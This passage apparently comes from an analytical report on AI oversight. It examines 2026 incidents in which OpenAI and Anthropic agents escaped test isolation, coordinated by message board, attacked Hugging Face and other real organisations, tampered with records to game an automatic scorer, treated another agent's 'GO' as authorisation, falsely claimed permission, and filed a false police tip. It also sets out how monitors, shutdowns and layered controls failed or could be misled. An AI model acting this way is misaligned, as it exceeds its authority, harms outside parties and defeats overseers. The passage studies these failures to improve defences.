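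Davies and Bearman found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have together published a measure for each of the five conditions, but none of them has published all five. The companies' methods differ and rely mostly on private tests, so outsiders cannot easily compare the models. Google DeepMind has seen a decline as well as OpenAI. It reports that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models, though the model's reasoning remains readable.

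*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes training models specifically to make their reasoning easier to monitor. Given the position paper's warning, the difficulty is to reward reasoning that reveals misbehaviour without teaching the model to write what the monitor rates favourably.

OpenAI is also studying monitors that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. It released Astra despite the decline because the model did better than Sol on OpenAI's alignment tests, and it describes monitoring as an additional layer of protection. It has said it will not let monitoring deteriorate beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. OpenAI does not specify that limit in the system card.

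## The Hugging Face incident and the alerts that did not stop it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally with reduced safeguards got past their network isolation and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model it never meant to release and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol.

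The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and the test's creators say that some may be impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The researchers, who investigated for the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get a passing score on tasks they could not solve.

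### Which safeguards were running

OpenAI left some safeguards off on purpose. A classifier that blocks help with hacking would also block a hacking test, so the company runs such tests without it to measure the most a model can do. Other safeguards were missing because OpenAI had so far used them mainly elsewhere.

| Control | During these evaluations | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated containers with no direct internet access | Running | Agents got past them |
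| Security monitoring of the research network | Running | It raised several alerts |
| Classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests | Off | They would have interfered with the measurement |
| The system prompts and agent software that customers get | Absent | Research models ran with simpler, generic prompts |
| Auto-review | Absent | OpenAI uses it in Codex |
| Chain-of-thought monitors | Absent | They covered many training runs and most of the staff's use of coding agents |

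The agents' reasoning contained plenty that a chain-of-thought monitor could have flagged. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent that saw others taking control of Hugging Face's machines, called this "clearly unethical" in its reasoning and declined to take part. No software was monitoring that reasoning at the time, so the refusal triggered no alert.

Another agent noted that its instructions did not cover attacking an outside company, and paused. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent took this as authorisation and continued. The refund agent's separate approval channel is meant to prevent an agent from treating another agent's message as authorisation.

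### Eight weeks of signals

People or software at OpenAI noticed something wrong on several occasions before the company connected its agents to the attack:

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The runs continued |
| 27 June | A security tool reported suspicious scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
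| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to a shared internal service | OpenAI opened a security incident, rebuilt the service and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | The security tool reported unusual use of internal accounts | Responders began stopping the runs five and a half hours later |
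| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their findings and made the link |

The agents first obtained data from inside Hugging Face on 11 July, two weeks after the June alert, and the attack lasted until 13 July. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and described the attacker as an autonomous AI agent, without knowing whose it was.

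By 19 July, agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and that activity, not the Hugging Face incident, triggered the alert that day. OpenAI could connect the two events only with Hugging Face's help, because the link depended on both companies' records. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server.

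The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but responders did not begin stopping the runs until 17:37. In between, at 14:43, agents were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

### Why the earlier signals did not stop the runs

In May, the information did not reach the people who would later run the response. OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled the July security incident did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. They therefore had no reason to ask whether agents in separate tests were working together.

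The responders already knew by the time of the decision on 27 June that agents were using a shared service as a message board and as a route into the network, so missing information does not explain it. The run would continue unless somebody found a reason to stop it, and OpenAI gives no reason for the advice to let it continue. One plausible explanation is that the alert looked like a sign that the test was working, since scanning a network is ordinary behaviour in a hacking test. Monitoring can show what happened, but people may still have to judge whether it was part of the task.

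On 5 July, staff treated the problem as a break-in to one service. They fixed the flaw, removed the exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. This dealt with the break-in, but the agents were still running into tasks they could not solve and looking for ways around them. They got back on the internet by a different route just after midnight on 8 July, at most about a day after the evaluations resumed.

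OpenAI observes that such behaviour does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety incident and security incident. A security team can repair a server without asking why a model attacked it, and an alignment team may study the model without knowing that the server is compromised. OpenAI is now specifying which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart.

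The company published two accounts on the same day, with slightly different assessments of its conduct. The technical report states that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the shorter account uses "should" instead of "could".

### What the missing safeguards might have done

OpenAI later tested the safeguards that had been absent, namely the system prompts and software that customers get. In preliminary experiments, these reduced the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Instructions can therefore be useful even though they enforce nothing and failed to protect Lemkin's database. The safeguards might still not have prevented the incident. Reducing 700 attackers by a factor of 100 would have left seven, and a single agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials and gave them to all the others.

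Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. OpenAI does not give the number of runs or say whether those actions would have reached the reviewer in normal use, where Codex submits only actions that need extra permission. The classifiers flagged the agents' ExploitGym output as unsafe, but those flags are weak evidence of the attack, because even a correct answer to an ExploitGym task involves hacking.

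OpenAI's most important claim is that the chain-of-thought monitoring it had deployed by late August would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The response on 19 July took five and a half hours, so a day's warning would have been enough if the staff had decided to act. They had two weeks' warning from the June alert and decided to let the run continue.

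Hindsight weakens this test, as it did OpenAI's replay of the long-running model. During its investigation, OpenAI had improved the monitor's recall on the types of behaviour that occurred in the incident. The result shows that the transcripts contained enough evidence for a monitor to recognise the behaviour, but not that a monitor built before the incident would have done so.

A fairer test of the July safeguards would run the 7 July version of the monitor on the same transcripts. Testing the current monitor would require cases of misbehaviour that nobody used to improve it. Either test should also count false alarms, since a monitor that paged the security team every hour would have given even earlier warning. OpenAI does not report how many other times its monitor would have paged the team in the same period.

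Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the result. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and received more than a thousand transcripts, but they did not see its report before publication. The scope of their work did not include checking the report's claims or assessing OpenAI's investigation process or planned changes.

The number of agents made this incident easier to detect than a lone agent's misconduct would be. Suppose a monitor has only a 1 percent chance of flagging each participating agent, and its errors are independent:

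```
at least one flag among  50 agents:  1 − 0.99^50   ≈ 39 percent
at least one flag among 700 agents:  1 − 0.99^700  ≈ 99.9 percent
```

More than 50 agents were using the main message board within a few hours of its first message, so even a weak monitor had a fair chance of giving an early warning. But its errors would probably not be independent, because many of the agents were copies of the same model and read the same messages. A monitor that misjudged one agent's reasoning might make the same mistake with hundreds of others.

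The agents also wrote openly about what they were doing, including their attempts to deceive the automatic scorer by tampering with their records. Other models may not be as open, as OpenAI's tests of Astra showed. In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to minimise the chance of models learning to hide their intentions.

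### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI stopped many research runs after the incident and gradually restored them under stricter isolation. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

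Besides monitoring all of Astra's tool use, OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. It estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models, though this varies widely between workloads. The extra computing power needed helps explain why a company might monitor only the uses it considers riskiest, as OpenAI did before July.

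The new rule for responding has two time limits:

1. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system identifies concerning activity.
2. For the most severe alerts, the system pages the responsible teams at any hour. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under the second limit, staff should pause a run when they are unsure, instead of letting it continue as happened on 27 June. If staff had applied this rule to the alert on 19 July, they would have paused the runs by about 12:33, more than two hours before agents were reading the stored secrets.

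But the rule helps only if the alert receives the highest severity grade, and it still depends on people, who may answer late or be too confident that the alert is false. OpenAI is working on software that ends an evaluation when the people it pages do not respond, but this would not help if staff wrongly dismiss an alert.

Stopping a large research operation also takes more than one step. Responders began ending the ExploitGym runs on 19 July and had blocked all new ones by the next day. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down every workload using that family of research models. On 29 July they found and shut down another version that was handling little traffic.

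Stopping one run does not remove what its agents have left behind, either. On 19 July, agents using a different research model found keys and code from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access. Responders had to delete 22 administrator accounts that models had created. To stop an agent, an organisation therefore needs to know where copies of the model are running and which accounts and programs the agents have created.

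### The shutdown that failed in September

On 20 September, two months after OpenAI had identified its agents as the attackers, another internal research model escaped its restrictions during training. The model was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. While trying to answer a research question, it found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

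The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, so most of the delay came after a person knew about the problem.

This case is better evidence for the monitor than the retrospective test is, because OpenAI could not have used it to improve the monitor beforehand. But it is only one case, and an agent contacting a forbidden website may be easier to notice than subtler misconduct. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that the security upgrades that followed the July attack had proved insufficient. That is true of the network restrictions and the shutdown, but detection had become much faster.

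IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its safety case, the structured argument that the run was safe enough to conduct, rested on two assumptions. It assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The second assumption held, but detection did not end the run.

An alert protects anyone only if the monitor raises it, a person or program decides to stop the run, and the stop works. If each step succeeds 90 percent of the time and the steps are independent, all three succeed only about 73 percent of the time (0.9³). The decision failed on 27 June and the shutdown failed on 20 September, so a better monitor would not have prevented either failure.

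OpenAI paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again. The pause ended on 1 October.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. In September, such a system could have eliminated nearly all of the two and a half hours if someone had given the order immediately. The 35 seconds do not include the time it takes for a monitor to detect a problem or for people to decide whether to give the order.

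Stopping a model's output also does not stop programs it has already started on other machines, such as those agents had left on Hugging Face's servers in July. A shutdown mechanism needs regular testing, as Grigorev's backups do. The equivalent of his nightly test would be to stop real runs on a schedule and time how long they take to stop.

OpenAI's products for outside developers can also raise an alert without stopping the agent. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that the monitoring system can block further steps only if the developer uses features that let it recognise a continuing conversation. For other requests through the same interface, the system can alert the developer but does not stop the conversation automatically. The monitoring does not cover Chat Completions, an alternative interface, though other safety checks still apply there. A shop that ran its refund agent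 on requests that produce only alerts would need its own software to receive each alert and suspend the agent. Otherwise the agent could keep paying refunds before anyone read the alert.

### Layers that fail together

OpenAI concludes from the incident that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust, and that each security goal needs several overlapping and independent ones. The benefit of extra layers depends heavily on whether they really are independent. Suppose three layers each miss 10 percent of attacks:

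```
independent misses:    0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent get through
misses that coincide:  up to 0.1, or 10 percent get through
```

In the worst case, the second and third layers add nothing, because they miss exactly the attacks that the first one missed.

A small shared weakness is enough to remove most of the benefit. Suppose that 2 percent of attacks have some feature that defeats all three layers, and that the layers miss the remaining attacks independently. If each layer still misses 10 percent of attacks overall, it must miss about 8.16 percent of that remainder:

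```
share that gets through = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0816³ ≈ 0.0205
```

About 2 percent of attacks now get through, roughly twenty times as many as would if the layers were fully independent. Almost all of the attacks that get through exploit the shared weakness, so making one layer better at catching ordinary attacks would hardly reduce the number.

One weakness that OpenAI's defences shared in July was organisational. The classifiers, auto-review, production prompts and chain-of-thought monitors were all absent from these runs because the runs were research evaluations. These defences work in different ways and could have appeared as separate layers in a diagram, so anyone checking whether layers are independent has to look at the rules for turning them on and off as well as at the technology.

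Agents in separate sandboxes could also all reach the same internal service, which could reach the internet. OpenAI now requires two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk work, one around the sandbox and one around the wider group of machines. It has also begun to isolate, restrict or replace the supporting services. The stolen sensor credentials suggest that agents that get past a preventive control may then be able to interfere with the monitoring that should detect them.

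Even fully independent layers offer limited protection against a large group of agents. If 1,200 agents each make one attempt and each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70 percent. In July, one success could be enough, because agents shared what they found. This is why cutting off communication between agents matters, even when each agent seems well contained.

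Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI is also trying to reduce the number of attempts. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The company now trains its models to report a broken task, ask for clarification or stop, and to distrust instructions from agents without the authority to give them.

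## Anthropic's search through 481 million transcripts

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then checked whether its own models had done anything similar without anyone noticing. It had kept the transcripts of its evaluations, so it could search runs that had ended months earlier.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first search, which covered 141,006 runs of hacking tests in which a model could have reached the internet. Staff began the search on 23 July and stopped all hacking tests the same day. By the next day they had found three incidents in which models had entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. It could contact only two of them at first, and neither had detected the intrusion.

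A fourth incident became known in August. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by the evaluation company Irregular, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. As in OpenAI's tests, the classifiers that accompany the public models were off.

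| Model | What it did | How it ended | Found in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Mistook a real company for a fictional target with nearly the same name, downloaded user data and deleted records | The company's system stopped responding | July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public source of most Python software; 15 outside systems installed it, and the model got into a security company's database | PyPI removed the package within an hour, and the session later timed out | July |
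| An internal research model | Lost its practice target when the machine shut down on schedule, looked for it elsewhere and broke into an unrelated company's system | The model recognised a real company and stopped | July |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally cut off its practice target, tried to give up, then entered an outsider's system and read one person's personal information | The model used up its token budget | August |

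### The incident that the first search missed

The Opus 4.6 run, from January 2026, was the oldest of the four. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, explains why the July search missed it. Anthropic had a large number of transcripts and wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, so it relied on an AI agent for the search. The agent overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR to review, and a scan of the missing set found the fourth incident.

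The search therefore failed when Anthropic chose which runs to examine, before anyone had to recognise an intrusion. The figure of 141,006 counts only the runs that Anthropic knew to check, so its exactness does not mean the search was complete.

The evidence of the January intrusion had existed for about seven months by then. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company's security work had neglected evaluations, especially those in other companies' environments. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

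### A much larger search with no new incidents

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 3,400 times as many transcripts. They included many evaluations unrelated to hacking, as well as training environments and the logs of agents that other agents had started. The search had two stages:

```
481,000,000   transcripts
      |       software looks for signs of internet access,
      |       such as web addresses
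  9,200,000   flagged (about 1.9 percent)
      |       Claude reviews each flagged transcript
          4   incidents, all of them already known
```

The software flagged 9.2 million transcripts. A person would need about 85 working years to read them at one minute each, so a model did the second review. Anthropic reports that the search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

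Either stage can miss an incident. If a tool reported only "upload complete", without an address, the software might pass over the transcript. Claude might also mistake a real intrusion for part of an exercise, as the models in the incidents had done.

The search found all four known incidents, which is encouraging but doesn't establish high recall. Even if the four were a random sample of all serious incidents, the search's true recall could be as low as 47 percent, at 95 percent confidence. They were not a random sample, because Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search. All four also came from the same partner's exercises, so the search might do worse on other kinds of incidents.

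How much the null result supports depends on how many further incidents someone suspects. If the search misses incidents independently of one another, the chance that it misses all of them is (1 − recall) raised to the number of incidents:

| Recall of the whole search | One further incident | Five further incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 47 percent | Missed 53 percent of the time | All missed 4 percent of the time |
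| 90 percent | Missed 10 percent of the time | All missed 0.001 percent of the time |

So the result is good evidence against a long series of similar intrusions, even if recall was poor, though much weaker evidence against a single one. The evidence against a series would be weaker if the misses shared a cause, just as layered defences are weaker when their failures share one.

Anthropic does not report recall for either stage. It could read a random sample of the 472 million transcripts that the software discarded, but even if 3,000 sampled transcripts were all harmless, 0.1 percent of the discarded transcripts, or about 470,000, could still be harmful. It would learn more by planting invented incidents of many kinds among the transcripts and counting how many pass both stages.

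### Why the July explanation did not last

The transcripts settled quickly what the models had done. Anthropic changed its mind about why they had done it.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. The models had been misinformed about the internet connection, and in their chains of thought they repeatedly described the systems they attacked as simulated. Anthropic accepted that they had believed this, "arguably reasonably", although it already criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone. It was also somewhat encouraged that the internal research model, the newest of the three models it then knew about, had stopped on its own.

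By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased, that they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they had pursued the task recklessly. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

The transcript is good evidence that Mythos 5 published the package and that it wrote "simulation" many times beforehand. It can't establish that the model attacked because it believed it was in a simulation. The model might have attacked anyway and written whatever made the next step seem acceptable. To find out, someone has to change that belief and see whether the behaviour changes.

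Anthropic did this by rerunning altered transcripts:

1. Researchers cut the transcript off shortly before an important decision.
2. They changed what the model had just seen, for example by adding signs that a system was real.
3. They had the model continue from there many times. In longer reruns, another Claude model imitated the tools' responses.
4. A grading model counted how often the original model still took the harmful action.

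### What the reruns revealed about each model

In its original run, Mythos 5's reasoning clearly treated what it saw as a sign of the real internet for only about 1 percent of its actions. When researchers showed separate copies of the model the same tool results one at a time, without the earlier conversation, the copies judged 79 percent of them to come from real systems. The model could evidently recognise the evidence, but the context of the run led it to interpret that evidence differently.

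The reruns then tested whether that reading controlled its behaviour:

| Change to the transcript | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Signs that the internet was real, added just before it committed to the upload | It wrote that the target might be real 88 percent of the time, up from about 11 percent, but still went ahead about as often as before |
| A line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22 percent of reruns it looked for a simulated alternative |
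| A reminder of which systems were in scope, as the latest message | It stopped 90 percent of the time |
| The same reminder, three turns earlier | It stopped 40 percent of the time |

If the model had acted because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, casting doubt on that belief should have made it more cautious, but only an explicit statement had a large effect. The scope reminders suggest that the model also continued because of its own recent activity. This is a warning to anyone who relies on an instruction near the start of a long run, such as Lemkin's code freeze.

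Opus 4.7 also attacked a real company, but for a different reason. When researchers asked it during the attack, it usually answered that the company was real and that it was authorised to access the system. Further evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut the rate of further contact from about 69 to 23 percent, and most of the remaining contact was reading. A direct message from the operator stopped further contact entirely. Clear statements of what is in scope would probably help this model more than realistic detail would.

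The research model's decision to stop turned out to be weak evidence of good judgment. Anthropic reran the transcript from the point where the model had recognised a real company, allowing up to ten actions each time, and the model backed off in only 5.5 percent of the reruns. It might have stopped later in some of the others. Still, the encouraging result in the July report came from a single run, which may have been lucky. A single transcript doesn't show how likely a model is to act the same way if the same situation comes up again.

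In the reruns, when researchers told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early Opus 4.6 had also tried to give up, but a fault in the test software made its command fail. It tried seven more times during the run. For this model, a working way to quit might have prevented the intrusion without any change to its training.

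In reruns, the simulated tools may behave differently from the real ones, and the model's earlier harmful steps remain in its context, which may make further ones more likely. Anthropic places more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage, because its grading models may be miscalibrated in a way that affects every condition equally.

### Asking the model, and looking inside it

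Anthropic also interrupted the transcripts with questions, and the answers depended heavily on the wording. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13 percent of the time in one set of questions, and 27 percent of the time when the researchers described its answer as a private note. When it acknowledged possible harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the acknowledgment in 56 percent of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7 percent.

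Opus 4.7 initially claimed authorisation 75 percent of the time. When researchers asked who exactly had granted it, the model always conceded that nobody had. That concession is correct, but it is probably a worse guide than the first answer to how the model was operating during the attack. Lemkin's questions to the Replit agent had the same weakness.

Interpretability tools examine the numerical activity inside a model, so their evidence does not depend on what the model writes. Anthropic used one tool that translates this activity into sentences. Among 234 actions for which Mythos 5's reasoning described the environment as simulated, the tool produced a signal meaning "this is real" for 44, or 19 percent. A second tool found slightly more activity associated with words such as "probably" than would be expected from the text.

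Both results are consistent with the model having doubts it did not write down. However, the translating tool can invent explanations, and Anthropic treats this evidence as inconclusive on its own. Anthropic also found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading. The main evidence for biased reasoning is therefore the reruns and the contrast between 1 and 79 percent.

A separate incident makes the original explanation even less convincing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests for which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately switched on internet access. Mythos 5 still took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, so such behaviour evidently does not require a connection left open by mistake.

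Anthropic could not fully explain from the training records why a model came to reason this way, and it found no single root cause. It did find that it had left some early training exercises out of the final version of Mythos 5. These exercises reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and staff had suspected that they made it lazy. Anthropic now calls the omission a mistake. In a later experiment, a version of the model trained with more such exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, compared with about 4.1 for Mythos 5.

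### Which monitors would have intervened

Stored transcripts also let an organisation test monitors on incidents that happened before the monitors were in use. Anthropic ran several monitors on the three incidents it had reported in July.

When a model tries to escape its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, Anthropic's new live monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that monitors of this kind catch the behaviour reliably, but it gives no detection rate. It also built them in response to these incidents, so the test is weakened by hindsight, as OpenAI's replays are.

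The classifiers that protect the public Claude Fable 5 from misuse would also have blocked all three. They reacted to the instructions, which described a hacking exercise, within the first 7,000 tokens, before any model had reached the internet. They would therefore have blocked a properly isolated exercise too.

Two other monitors gave mixed results:

| | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
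| Auto mode: share of actions blocked | 66 percent | 55 percent | 7 percent |
| Offline monitor: share of actions flagged | About 1 percent | About 50 percent during the attack | Incident flagged, but probably only because the model had described the harm |

Auto mode, the blocking monitor in Claude Code, would have stopped or redirected two of the three attacks. Anthropic suspects that the monitor let most of the research model's actions through because they looked like an ordinary exercise, which it was instructed to allow.

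A monitor's effect depends on what happens after a block as well as on how often it blocks. In auto mode, the agent sees the refusal and can choose another action, so a 7 percent block rate restricts it little. A monitor with the same rate that ended the run at its first alert would stop 97 percent of attacks within 50 actions, assuming its decisions were independent. It would also end many legitimate exercises unless its false positive rate were very low.

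The offline monitor is a two-stage system that uses Claude Opus 4.8 to look mainly for sabotage. It would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it classified the activity as permitted based on the model's claim that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent of actions, up from about 1 percent.

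Removing the reasoning everywhere would not solve the problem, because the same monitor probably detected the research model's attack only from what that model wrote. Developers could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and investigate if either run raises an alert. This would roughly double the computation and add false alarms, but a persuasive chain of thought could no longer clear an agent by itself. Anthropic has instead added another offline classifier with instructions aimed at incidents like these, and says it will make its main offline monitor harder to mislead.

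### The false police tip

On 9 October 2026, a month after the September assessment, Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Models had run commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms, reached restricted data, and got around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. The company considers these cases significantly less severe than the earlier incidents and reports minimal real-world impact. They are therefore consistent with its statement that the large search found nothing else of similar severity, but they show that the statement does not cover less severe cases like these.

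In one case, Anthropic asked the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a site about unsolved murders in Philadelphia and sent a tip through the police form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts and making purchases, but did not mention submitting forms. Saltzer and Schroeder had warned about such gaps in lists of prohibitions. A software-enforced list of permitted actions that included only reading pages would have prevented the tip.

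Bot Mutiny cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September. The police say Anthropic notified them on 7 October, while Anthropic says it was 8 October. By the police's date, the notification came 81 days after the tip. Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 of those days, so faster detection would have shortened the delay far more than faster reporting.

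The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". They then found the tip in the website's records. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. The website's records mattered because Anthropic's transcript could show what the model had submitted, but not what happened to the tip afterwards.

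Anthropic says the model was apparently producing example content for its task, not trying to mislead anyone. After the experience of July and September, the company adds that further analysis may change its view of these cases. The police considered the false tip serious whatever the model's reasoning, and their statement pointed out that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

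*Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents had also filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department, which processed none of them. White House officials then said that AI companies must notify affected parties and fix security incidents involving their models.

Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". Unlike monitoring, this measure does not depend on recognising a bad action. Anthropic has also built tools that blocked every disclosed case in testing, but these were again cases it already knew about.

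Cutting off the internet makes a test less realistic, so it may reveal less about how a model behaves when it has access. The control also works only if the connection is off. Anthropic had believed that the environments in the four hacking incidents were offline. Its August guidance therefore requires outside evaluators to check the isolation before every evaluation and to confirm that each task can be solved. It also advises them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". A model that finds an open connection can still follow the first instruction, but the second gives it a reason to doubt that the connection is real.

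### Outside access to the records

Anthropic chose which transcripts to search, designed the reruns and judged the severity of what it found. Conrad Stosz, of the AI oversight lab Transluce, welcomed the October disclosure but told TechCrunch that it underlined the need for independent verification.

In September, Anthropic announced an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the four hacking incidents. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with the investigators. It initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. The wider access means METR can check how Anthropic selected its evidence as well as how it interpreted it.

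The terms of METR's access varied widely in its other work on Anthropic in the autumn. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's August risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. In October, Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026).

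METR's wider access let it see evidence that readers could not. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI speeds up the company's research, states that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

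## Crash records from automated cars, and who controls them

METR could examine Anthropic's records only because Anthropic agreed. Investigators of automated-car crashes often need the company's cooperation too, because the car sends its data to the company whose system they are investigating. After a crash in San Francisco in 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise had detailed records but described them incompletely to regulators. After a crash in Florida in 2019, Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it did not have data that was in fact on its servers.

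### How a Cruise car classified a collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian who was crossing against a red light. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran over her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and then drove on with her underneath it. Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned. The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the crash, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told regulators.

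Exponent's timeline counts from the moment the Cruise car touched the pedestrian:

| Seconds | What the records show |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 21.7 mph. The Cruise car is tracking both but does not predict that either will enter its lane |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane. This is the last moment at which braking could prevent contact |
| −0.25 | The car starts to brake and steer right |
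| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software classifies the collision as a side impact |
| +1.78 | The car stops |
| +1.83 | The car moves off again to pull over |
| +5.8 | One wheel has turned by a different amount from the others, so the software detects a fault and orders an immediate stop |
| +8.8 | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

The car's next move depended on how its software classified the collision at zero seconds. Just before contact, the car's lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, bent towards the neighbouring lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. After a frontal collision the car would have made an emergency stop, but after a side collision it was supposed to pull over into the outermost lane. It was already in that lane,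 but its map marked the lane's edge wrongly, so the software rejected the position and drove the car forward.

Pulling over was meant to be a safe fallback, like the HALT command for Cofer's taxiing aircraft. It was dangerous here because the software chose it based on a wrong estimate. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably not have avoided hitting the pedestrian, but that an attentive one would have noticed the impact and kept the car stopped. In the recall report published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Cruise gave the same explanation for the car's second movement. NHTSA records that the recall affected 950 vehicles and Cruise said its new software would have kept the car stationary.

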